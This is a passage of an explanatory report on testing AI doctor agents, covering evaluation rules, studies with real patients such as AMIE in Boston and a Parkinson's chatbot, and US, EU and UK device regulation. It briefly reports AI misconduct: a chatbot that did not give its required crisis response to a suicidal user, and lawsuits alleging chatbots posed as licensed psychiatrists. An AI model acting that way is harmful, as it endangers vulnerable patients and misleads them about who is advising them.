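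Two of SCARF's rules could hide dangerous errors. The first combines the results from several people by majority, so a case counts as an emergency if two people receive emergency advice and a third is advised to stay at home, even though a real patient might receive the third person's advice. The second removes cases on which generally better tools do worse, because such cases don't predict overall performance. In the Macquarie test of new cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy with forced answers but never chose emergency care for asthma in the 25-run comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall accuracy and chose it every time. The second rule would probably remove that asthma case. A safety test should keep any emergency that physicians can recognise, however the tools perform on it.

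Kopka and Feufel leave open how to handle language models that answer the same input differently, and how to supply facts that a vignette doesn't contain. A report on a doctor agent should therefore add the following to SCARF's requirements:

- the number of different illnesses behind each error rate, as well as the number of responses
- the exact instructions sent with each case, and the results in at least one other answer format
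- how the simulated patient handled questions that the vignette didn't answer, and how its answers compared with those of real people
- the share of dangerous errors that the language-model grader found, and the share of safe conversations it flagged
- the locked configuration, the dates of the test and the date on which any of the cases became public
- the results of every run, including any that gave less urgent advice than the majority

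## What studies with real patients have shown

Tests with written cases can't show how an agent performs with people who are ill. Several groups have now tested agents with real patients, but most measured what the agent wrote, or what patients and doctors thought of it. Very few checked what happened to the patients' health.

### Four study designs

Researchers can test an agent on real patients in four main ways, which differ in what they can establish and in how much they expose patients to the agent's errors.

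| Design | How it works | What it can establish | Risk to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | The agent processes messages or records from patients whom clinicians have already treated | How often the agent agrees with physicians on real cases | None from its advice, because no patient receives it |
| Silent running | The agent works on current cases beside normal care, and its output stays hidden | Whether it copes with cases as they arrive | Almost none |
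| Supervised use | Patients talk to the agent while a clinician watches or reviews | Whether patients can use it, and what errors it makes with them | Depends on how fast the clinician notices an error |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides who gets the agent and who gets something else | Whether the agent caused a difference in the outcome measured | Depends on the supervision |

Silent running works better for software that reads scans than for software that interviews people, because a doctor agent has to talk to the patient and researchers can hide only its conclusions. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, French general practitioners interviewed new patients as usual while an AI tool listened in the background and wrote its own history. This tested whether the tool recorded the answers correctly, but not whether an agent would have asked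 the right questions, because the doctors asked them.

A randomised trial gives the best evidence of cause, but only for the outcomes it measures and the alternative it tests against. A trial that compares patients' satisfaction with two chatbots doesn't show whether either is safe.

### Text messages from Medicaid patients

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* used 2,000 past text messages that 1,679 patients had sent to a clinical network in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. All the patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They averaged four emergency department visits a year, about four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid, so they were sicker or had less access to other care than most.

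Harm here meant a hazard in the message, such as a cardiac, obstetric or mental health danger. The researchers did not count injuries. Three physicians from the network labelled each message without seeing any AI output, and found hazards in 165, or 8.2%. The researchers' affiliations include Waymark, a San Francisco company.

They then tested 13 configurations, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with simpler classifiers and combinations. To qualify to work without a physician, a tool had to catch at least 80% of the hazards and clear at least 80% of the harmless messages. No configuration met both thresholds, and the best balanced single tool caught 59.4% of hazards and cleared 59.2% of harmless messages. The target was fairly lenient, since a tool could miss one hazard in five and still pass, while Verily's limit for urgent undertriage was one in twenty.

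Two arrangements did reach a looser target, which required only high sensitivity and left a clinician to read every flagged message.

| Per 1,000 messages | High-sensitivity screen | Review based on disagreement between tools |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 729 | 878 |
| Share of hazards caught | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |

Neither arrangement saves clinicians much work. With the more sensitive one, they would still read 878 of every 1,000 messages, and the 122 left unread would contain five hazards, or about one in every 24 messages. If they instead picked 878 messages at random, they would find about 88% of the hazards, only six percentage points fewer than with the more sensitive arrangement.

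These results look much worse than those the same companies' models have achieved on written cases. One reason is that real messages are short and informal. They averaged 28 words, and 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scenarios scripted by physicians. The tools also had to judge a single message, whereas a doctor agent could reply with a question. But missing information can't fully explain the poor results, because the physicians agreed well on which messages were hazardous (κ = 0.82).

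### Doctronic's comparison with clinicians

Doctronic, the company whose agent renews prescriptions in Utah, also studied past cases. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat et al., 2025) compared the agent with board-certified clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent care telehealth visits. The agent's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the visits with different diagnoses preferred the agent's in 36.1% and the clinician's in 9.3%, and rated the rest as equivalent.

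A language model did much of the matching. The researchers assessed safety by looking for hallucinations, meaning diagnoses or treatments that the clinical findings did not support, and found none. They did not measure whether patients recovered. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, so the company was in effect assessing its own product.

Agreement with a clinician is evidence of accuracy only if the clinician was right and decided independently. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers many more visits, 102,059 in virtual primary care, and clinicians chose a diagnosis from an AI's list in 84.2% of them. They could see the list before choosing, so some may have picked a diagnosis because the AI suggested it. The same problem would affect Doctronic's 81% in any cases where its clinicians read the agent's conclusions first.

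The very high agreement on treatment may also be due to the kind of visit studied. Many minor infections are treated similarly regardless of the exact diagnosis, and people with crushing chest pain are less likely to book a video appointment. A sample of 500 such visits provides reasonable evidence about common complaints but may include very few emergencies.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE has had the most closely supervised test. Brodeur and colleagues ran it from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The participants were adults with an urgent care appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care. The researchers excluded people who were known to be pregnant, had mental health complaints, lacked a laptop or desktop computer, or did not speak English as their main language.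 About half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made over half of the practice's urgent care visits at the time.

The physician who watched each chat stayed out of the patient's sight and had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

1. immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
2. significant emotional distress related to the chat
3. potential for clinical harm
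4. a request from the patient to end the session.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 completed chats. After each one, the supervising physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

The preprint describes three chats in which the supervising physician added something. In one, AMIE had told a patient that a past operation was still to come, and the physician corrected the date. In another, the patient needed clearer advice on when to seek emergency care. In the third, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. This last case was a near miss, because the physician judged that AMIE had not ruled out the emergency. If the emergency had been real, AMIE might have missed it without a supervisor.

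The study has since appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). News reports of that version give 98 patients instead of 100 because the analysis left out two people who completed the chat but missed their appointment. Both saw their doctor later, and missing the visit did not harm them.

The reported number of corrections also differs. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* lists one hallucination and five chats with added clinical information, which makes six if no chat had both. The hallucination is probably the wrong operation date, which would leave up to three additions that the preprint did not describe.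 A doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

To measure diagnostic accuracy, three internists reviewed each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared in AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
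| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

The 90% figure is partly circular. No test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so the reviewers relied on clinical judgement, mostly that of a treating doctor who had received AMIE's list before the visit. However, 16 of the 60 doctors who completed a survey said they had not had time to read the list. AMIE also did well on the 46 diagnoses that a test had confirmed, though slightly less well than on the others.

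Physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patients and knew the clinic, which put AMIE at a disadvantage, but their plans may also have benefited from the history AMIE took. The study had only 98 patients, so finding no significant difference in safety doesn't establish that the plans were equally safe. Neither the patients nor the treating doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the plans didn't affect care.

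Doctors who had read the transcript said it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 visits. This supports using AMIE to take a history before an appointment, which is the use the researchers tested. Google's parent company paid for the study.

### The rule of three

A study with no safety stops does not show that the true rate is zero. If each chat has a probability *p* of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

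**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 chats, the limit is 3%, so the Boston result is compatible with a true rate of up to three stops per 100 chats. In a service with a million consultations a year, that would be 30,000. Doctronic's 500 visits without a hallucination leave a rate of up to 0.6%. (Under Verily's stricter rule, the 3 becomes about 3.7.)

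The rule applies only if every chat tests the same product. After 50 chats, Brodeur and colleagues changed AMIE's model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. However, each version had only about 50 chats, so the limit for each version alone is about 6%. The rule also assumes that the supervisors noticed every chat they should have stopped.

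For missed emergencies, *n* is the number of patients who had an emergency. Clinic staff had tried to screen out all such patients beforehand, so *n* may have been zero. If so, AMIE had no emergencies to miss, and the 3% limit does not apply to its miss rate. Screening is imperfect, and two people who started the chat wanted help with something other than the complaint in their chart. But even if screening missed a few emergencies, that would be far too few to estimate how often AMIE misses them.

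Dropping the screening would not have helped much in a study of this size. If 0.5% of patients have a life-threatening problem, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume for symptom checkers, there is a 61% chance that a group of 100 includes no such patients.

The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", according to Hits Radio. The president of the Royal College of GPs similarly said that such a closely supervised study can't show how safe the approach would be without that supervision.

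### A randomised trial of visit preparation

A larger Google study randomly assigned users and did not supervise the agent live, but the agent's task was easier. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* offered users of the Google Health app help preparing for an appointment. The agent asked about the reason for the visit, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. The study compared two versions of the agent, one more concise than the other, with a control chatbot that used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had minimal instructions.

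The researchers randomised 5,960 US adults, but only 802 had a relevant conversation that was included in the analysis. Their average age was about 50. Most were preparing for specialist appointments, annual check-ups or visits about chronic conditions, and only 13.6% of the conversations concerned an acute problem in primary care. Like the Boston study, this one excluded pregnancy and mental health disorders.

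| | Preparation agent | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patients satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Preparation that clinicians rated comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |

These are sizeable gains from changing only the instructions, and they fit the SymptomAI finding that an agent does better when it leads the conversation. But patients answered the survey for only 460 of the 866 conversations, and those who found the tool useless may have been less likely to respond.

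The evidence on harm is weaker. Three primary care clinicians rated all the chatbots highly for medical safety on a five-point scale. But they read only a sample of completed sessions, and patients had abandoned 42% of the conversations. People whom a chatbot frightened or confused would have been more likely to leave, so the clinicians would have been less likely to read their conversations. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings, so patient satisfaction is not evidence of safe or thorough content.

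Because the control group also used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether patients are better off with the agent than with no chatbot. All the authors worked at Google, which made the app and the model.

### A Parkinson's chatbot in public use

Some evidence comes from observing people who choose to use products already on the market or free to the public, rather than assigning them to do so. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, analysed all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of jAImes, a German chatbot about Parkinson's disease. Patients, carers and health professionals use it anonymously. The chatbot answers from 221 selected documents and is not allowed to diagnose, recommend doses or change treatment, so its task is much narrower than a doctor agent's.

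The researchers looked for clinically critical errors in the conversations. A language model first rated every conversation and classed 1,803 (88.6%) as good. Clinicians reviewed 45 of the conversations that the software or users had flagged and confirmed five critical events. They then read 100 randomly selected conversations from the "good" group and found four more.

The rate of four in 100 applies to the "good" conversations, which make up most of the chatbot's traffic. If the sample is representative, about 72 of these 1,803 conversations contained a critical error, with an interval of roughly 29 to 177. Reviewing only flagged conversations had found five. A company that investigates only the conversations its automated grader flags could therefore miss most of the dangerous ones.

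The confirmed events included unsuitable advice to use the drug memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease. In another conversation, a user explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot did not give the emergency response its instructions required. No clinician was monitoring conversations live, and the automated check ran only after the 129 days ended. The operators then strengthened the crisis instructions but could not contact the user, because the service collects no names. For the same reason, nobody knows whether any of the errors led to an injury.

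Before launch, the chatbot went through about six months of informal testing, including attempts by clinicians to break its safeguards, but no structured safety study. German public research funds and a university research centre paid for the evaluation, and the Parkinson Stiftung, a patient foundation, paid for the chatbot. The chatbot's developer and the foundation's president co-wrote the study. To limit this conflict of interest, only clinicians with no ties to either decided which events were critical.

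### Do patients fare as well?

No published trial has shown that patients who rely on an unsupervised AI doctor agent fare as well as patients in ordinary care. Lange and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no earlier study that had even prospectively monitored such a system's conversations for safety.

*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a Chinese trial in which 2,138 patients took part. It tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 without it, and patients who used PreA found it easier to communicate with the specialist. These results concern only the visit itself, and a specialist still saw every patient. Consultations may have been shorter because the specialists already had the facts, or because they asked fewer questions of their own.

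In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, Cheng (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that compared the care patients intended to seek with the care they sought after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This result is closer to the effect of an unsupervised agent, because patients acted on the advice. However, appropriate use of services is an indirect measure of health, and the average can improve even if the tool wrongly reassures a few patients who are then seriously harmed.

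*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) reports that researchers in Nairobi asked whether patients benefited from the tool. However, the tool checks clinicians' notes and does not advise patients directly.

A trial of health outcomes would have to be large because serious harm is rare. Suppose 0.5% of patients in ordinary care come to serious harm after a consultation, and a trial must rule out a rise to 0.75% with the agent. If the agent is as safe as ordinary care, the trial would need about 12,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that rise. Recruiting that many patients is possible, since about 40,000 people enrolled in the SymptomAI study. Following up with patients is harder. In the visit-preparation trial, patients answered the 14-day survey for only 95 of the 866 conversations. Researchers would need access to hospital and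 death records, because a patient whom the agent wrongly told to stay at home may be too ill to answer a survey.

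## When software that talks to patients is a medical device

A company must give a regulator evidence before release only if its product is legally a medical device and the regulator enforces the rules for that kind of device. Two agents built on the same model can therefore face very different requirements.

### Three versions of one chatbot

US law defines a medical device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. Whether a product qualifies depends first on its intended use. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing paper for its advisers, defines this as the general purpose that the people legally responsible for a product's labelling objectively intend it to have. A foundation model usually has no medical purpose of its own, so the agency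 looks at the product a company builds on it.

Suppose a company sells three versions of one chatbot, and the 62-year-old woman with indigestion uses each of them.

| Version | What it does | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Explains indigestion and lists the signs of a heart attack, in the same terms for everyone | Probably not a device |
| Hospital advice | Asks about her symptoms and tells her to go to hospital tonight | A device, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
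| Prescribing | Asks about her symptoms and prescribes a medicine to reduce stomach acid | A device that the FDA would expect to regulate |

Unlike the hospital-advice version, the information version doesn't assess the patient, so it is much like a health encyclopedia. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since January 29.

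But the FDA also lists software for which it exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules because the risk is low. The list includes software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. It also includes questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health care facility. Verily's agent and the hospital-advice chatbot do much the same things.

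It is unclear whether the list covers a chatbot that writes its own questions and answers. The FDA's 2024 briefing paper gives the example of an app that looks up a herb and a drug and reports known interactions. That app falls under enforcement discretion, but a generative version could also direct the patient to a different combination, a new medical function that its maker never intended. The hospital-advice chatbot could similarly tell the woman which of her pills to stop.

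Software that prescribes is a much clearer case. According to the FDA's *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply?*, the agency generally exercises enforcement discretion for software that helps patients manage a condition only if the software gives no specific treatment or treatment suggestions. State law separately governs who may prescribe. Utah's agreement with Doctronic relaxes state rules, but a state can't change the federal definition of a device.

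### Whether a disclaimer changes the status

OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A statement like this is evidence of intended use, but under the federal rule that the FDA cites, a product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it can also be evidence.

Suppose the company adds "for information only, not medical advice" to all three versions. The disclaimer is accurate for the information version and supports the company's position. It contradicts the design of the hospital-advice version, which still asks the woman about her own symptoms and tells her what to do, and it would be absurd on the prescribing version. A disclaimer would support the company's position better if the company changed the software to match it, for example by stopping the software from assessing individual symptoms.

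The FDA has shown that it will not rely only on a company's description of its product. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells fitness trackers, about a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. WHOOP presented the feature as a wellness product, but the FDA cited its daily blood pressure estimates and the phrase "medical grade", according to the National Law Review. The letter shows how the FDA interprets the law, but it doesn't settle the question because it contains allegations and is not a court ruling.

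The FDA has taken a similar view of chatbots. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reports that the agency judges how directive an output is by its substance, so an instruction is still an instruction if the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor".

### Software for clinicians and software for wellness

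Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device altogether. One exclusion covers decision support for clinicians. A function must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
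4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Patient-facing software fails the third criterion because its user is not a professional. It would usually have trouble meeting the fourth too, because a patient who reads an explanation of why her symptoms suggest reflux may not know what it leaves out.

The exclusion applies to each function separately, so one product can contain functions that are excluded and functions that are not. If an agent takes a history and sends the doctor a list of possible diagnoses, that function might be excluded, but showing the list to the patient, as AMIE did in Boston, would not be. The FDA also considers that a function fails the fourth criterion if it supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's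 output. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours therefore falls under FDA oversight, while software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease for a doctor can stay outside it.

The fourth criterion requires only that the software make it possible for clinicians to review its recommendations independently. A product can therefore qualify for the exclusion even if clinicians miss most of its errors, as the physicians did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

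The other important exclusion covers wellness software, which is not a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, according to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). A coaching app that suggests an earlier bedtime qualifies. If the app links sleep to a lower risk of a chronic disease, it is no longer excluded but falls under enforcement discretion, provided the software itself is low-risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. An app that asks about chest pain and recommends a level of care falls outside the wellness policy.

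Congress would normally have to amend the law to bring excluded software under the device rules, but enforcement discretion is the FDA's own policy, which the agency can revise. A company that now sells the hospital-advice chatbot without review could later be required to have it reviewed.

### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA places every device in one of three classes, and higher classes face stricter controls. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device exists.

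| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Usually no premarket review | Lowest risk | Compliance with general controls, such as registration and honest labelling |
| 510(k) notification | Low to moderate risk, and a similar device is already legally on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate |
| De Novo request | Low to moderate risk, but no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a new type of device |
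| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical data |

A 510(k) can be much easier than the other two reviews because the company bases its case on a comparison with the predicate. If the two devices have the same intended use and their differences raise no new safety problems, the company may not need a clinical study.

A doctor agent that questions adults about any symptom would probably struggle to find a predicate. The FDA wrote in 2024 that new intended uses would go through De Novo or premarket approval. It said that uses such as diagnosing across broad areas of medicine, or delivering care directly to patients with little or no professional oversight, will require new kinds of evidence. A company can avoid many of these requirements by choosing a narrower task.

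### What the language model may do in UpDoc

UpDoc, a California company, took the narrower approach. Its app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and patients can talk to it by voice or text. The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later, on December 23 (K253281). In a press release six months later, UpDoc (2026) called the app the first cleared medical software that uses "patient-facing large language models".

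The documents that the agency published describe something much more modest than an AI doctor. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator in class II, available only on prescription. Its predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. The product divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose | The patient's clinician |
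| Collect glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms | The conversational agent, manual entry or, for glucose, a connected device |
| Calculate the next dose | Software that follows the clinician's rules |
| Give the patient the instruction | The agent or the app |

UpDoc records whether a symptom is present but does not diagnose or interpret symptoms. If the clinician's protocol covers the symptom, the software may change the dose, or lock itself and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the protocol doesn't cover it, the software always locks and gives that advice, so this deferral doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The software also limits each change in dose to 20% unless the clinician specifies another limit.

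The clearance includes a plan for later updates. UpDoc may add languages, new insulins and new ways to enter data without another application, but every update must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Deterministic means that the same inputs always produce the same dose, so UpDoc can't use the plan to have a language model calculate doses.

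The two FDA documents refer only to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and don't mention a language model, so the claim that a language model powers it comes from the company. The consultancy Innolitics notes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the public record doesn't identify any model, version or settings. On the day of the press release, Innolitics could not rule out that the company meant a newer clearance, but by August it was treating K253281 as the clearance in question, as does the law firm Steptoe in *The Weekly Inference*.

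Judging from these records, the model is permitted to collect information from the patient and pass on instructions that other software has calculated. That role still carries risk. Suppose a patient says that her morning reading was "one-fifteen" and the agent records 150. With a target of 80 to 130, 115 is in range and 150 is too high, so the calculator could follow its rules correctly and still recommend too much insulin. The 20% limit would reduce the harm but not prevent the mistake. The agent could also fail to record "I feel a bit shaky" as a symptom, in which case the software wouldn't lock.

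The public summaries give no error rate for this step. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but, according to the FDA summary, performed no clinical testing for the application. Its founders had earlier led a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based insulin assistant. But that trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before UpDoc publicly described its product as using language models, so the results may not apply to the present agent.

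UpDoc's press release describes a platform that adjusts medications, arranges laboratory orders and coordinates care. The FDA cleared only insulin instructions for one type of diabetes, so its decision is not evidence about the platform's other functions.

In September 2026, three months after the press release, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Its source, a US health department spokesperson, wrote that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet a "generative AI-enabled device". The article also quotes UpDoc's chief executive but does not discuss the apparent contradiction.

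The most likely explanation is how the FDA defines a "GenAI-enabled device". Its 2024 briefing paper uses the term for a device in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's main output is a dose that deterministic software calculates, and patients can enter their data without talking to the agent, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the language model isn't integral. One could also argue that it is, since the conversation is a large part of how the product works. The FDA has not publicly explained how it classified UpDoc. If the model isn't integral, both claims are true, because the agency has cleared a product that contains a patient-facing language model but has not authorised one in which the model makes the medical decision.

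### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's stated purpose, which it calls the intended purpose. This is taken from the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation. The regulation would not normally cover a chatbot that explains indigestion in general terms. It would cover the hospital-advice and prescribing versions, because both have a medical purpose for an individual patient.

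The regulation has four device classes, rising from I through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 sets the class for software. Software starts in class IIa if people use its information to make diagnosis or treatment decisions. It moves up to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

Read literally, Rule 11 could put almost any general triage agent in class III, because a missed heart attack can kill. Under official EU guidance, which is less strict, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. In a critical situation, software that drives the next step would be in class IIb, while software that itself diagnoses or treats would be in class III. A maker could therefore reasonably put a triage agent for adults with any symptom in class IIb, but would have to defend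 that choice.

An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess products in classes IIa, IIb and III before sale. This is the main practical difference from the United States, where the hospital-advice chatbot might reach patients under enforcement discretion without outside review. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including to Rule 11, that would put some software in a lower class.

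The AI Act adds further duties. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body, so a triage agent in class IIa or above would qualify. Its maker must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. Its starting dates have been under revision since November 2025, when the Commission proposed a delay:

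| Duty | Date in the Act as adopted in 2024 | Latest date in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI system | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emergency patient triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in devices that need a notified body | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A delay under the AI Act doesn't postpone the medical device rules, so a triage agent sold in the EU today needs the assessment that Rule 11 requires.

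### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies 2002 regulations that are based on older EU law and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Much of the software that advises patients therefore falls into class I, for which the maker declares conformity itself and registers the product. The hospital-advice chatbot could need assessment by a notified body in Dublin but only its maker's declaration in London. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

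The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, which would narrow this gap. The first major part of its reforms took effect in June 2025 and strengthened makers' duties to monitor devices on sale and report serious incidents. The agency runs AI Airlock, where companies and regulators work through the problems of testing particular AI devices. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

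The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards that can apply to health software even if it is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers the maker, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use. Both require a log of hazards, a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, and a qualified clinician who takes responsibility for the process. For each hazard in its log, the maker has to record how it reduced the risk.

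These standards don't require a particular rate of undertriage, and the written argument is only as good as its evidence. They also don't cover a chatbot that a patient downloads herself, because no NHS organisation has deployed it.

### General chatbots that nobody sells as devices

General chatbots are the hardest case for the law, because millions of people ask them about their health but their makers don't sell them as medical devices. Commercial chatbots are currently outside the US FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive.

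The makers of general chatbots base their legal case on intended use. They argue that a chatbot that also writes emails and computer code doesn't become a medical device just because some users ask it about chest pain, and that people ask search engines the same questions. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accepted much of this argument in January 2026. Speaking of products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, he said "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026), but added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. Britain's MHRA took a similar position in 2023. It considered a general-purpose model unlikely to be a device if its developer made no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer had adapted it for a medical purpose.

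Industry groups also argue that heavy regulation would keep useful tools from patients. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments on generative AI in devices by early November 2026. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access and discourage investment. It also asks the agency not to count tools that don't meet the legal definition as devices. Few critics would object to that request as worded, because the dispute is over which chatbots meet the definition.

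Critics focus on how people use the products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. The FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, yet more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to OpenAI figures that Steptoe cites.

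The makers' argument is reasonable for a general chatbot that answers an occasional medical question, but weaker for a dedicated health product. OpenAI built a separate health space for medical records and has published physicians' ratings of how often its model misses red flags. Both are evidence that the company designed the product to help people judge their own symptoms, and the FDA's test covers design as well as disclaimers. The comparison with Google is also weaker here, because a search engine traditionally returned pages for the user to interpret, while a chatbot can ask the woman with indigestion how long the pain has lasted and tell her what to do.

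Current practice also favors companies that keep their product's purpose vague. UpDoc stated a narrow purpose and did not let the language model determine the dose, yet it had to obtain clearance. The FDA lists software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose as a device. But if a patient asks a general chatbot how many units to inject and it answers, no regulator has required its maker to test that answer. A rule based on what the product does would treat the two calculations alike, but it would be harder to enforce, since a general chatbot can perform thousands of medical functions and regulators would have to decide which ones its maker is responsible for.

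Other authorities have begun to act. Steptoe reports that Illinois and Rhode Island have banned AI therapy, and that a San Francisco court is handling about a dozen cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to provide information. Lawsuits can compensate families and make companies more careful, but they usually follow an injury. None of these measures requires a company to show how often its chatbot misses an emergency before patients use it.

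## How the proposed tests map onto regulators' requirements

The maker of a medical device must keep written evidence that the device is safe. Regulators and engineers developed the rules for this evidence around products whose outputs they could specify in advance, but a doctor agent can receive any message and write any reply. A test result helps the maker satisfy a regulator only if the maker can link it to a specific requirement.

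### What makers of medical software already have to do

Five duties apply most directly to doctor agents, and international standards describe how to fulfil three of them. Companies can usually choose another method, but most follow the standards because the FDA and European assessors recognise them.

| Duty | Main standard or rule | What the maker of a doctor agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO 14971 | List the ways the agent could hurt someone, reduce those risks and judge what remains |
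| Software life cycle | IEC 62304 | Write requirements, test the software against them, record every version and follow up faults |
| Usability | IEC 62366-1 | Watch typical users attempt the tasks in which a mistake could hurt them |
| Clinical evaluation | EU Medical Device Regulation; in the US, depends on the route to market | Show with clinical data that the agent does what it should for its intended patients |
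| Change control | Quality system rules | Assess each change before release and decide whether a regulator must review it |

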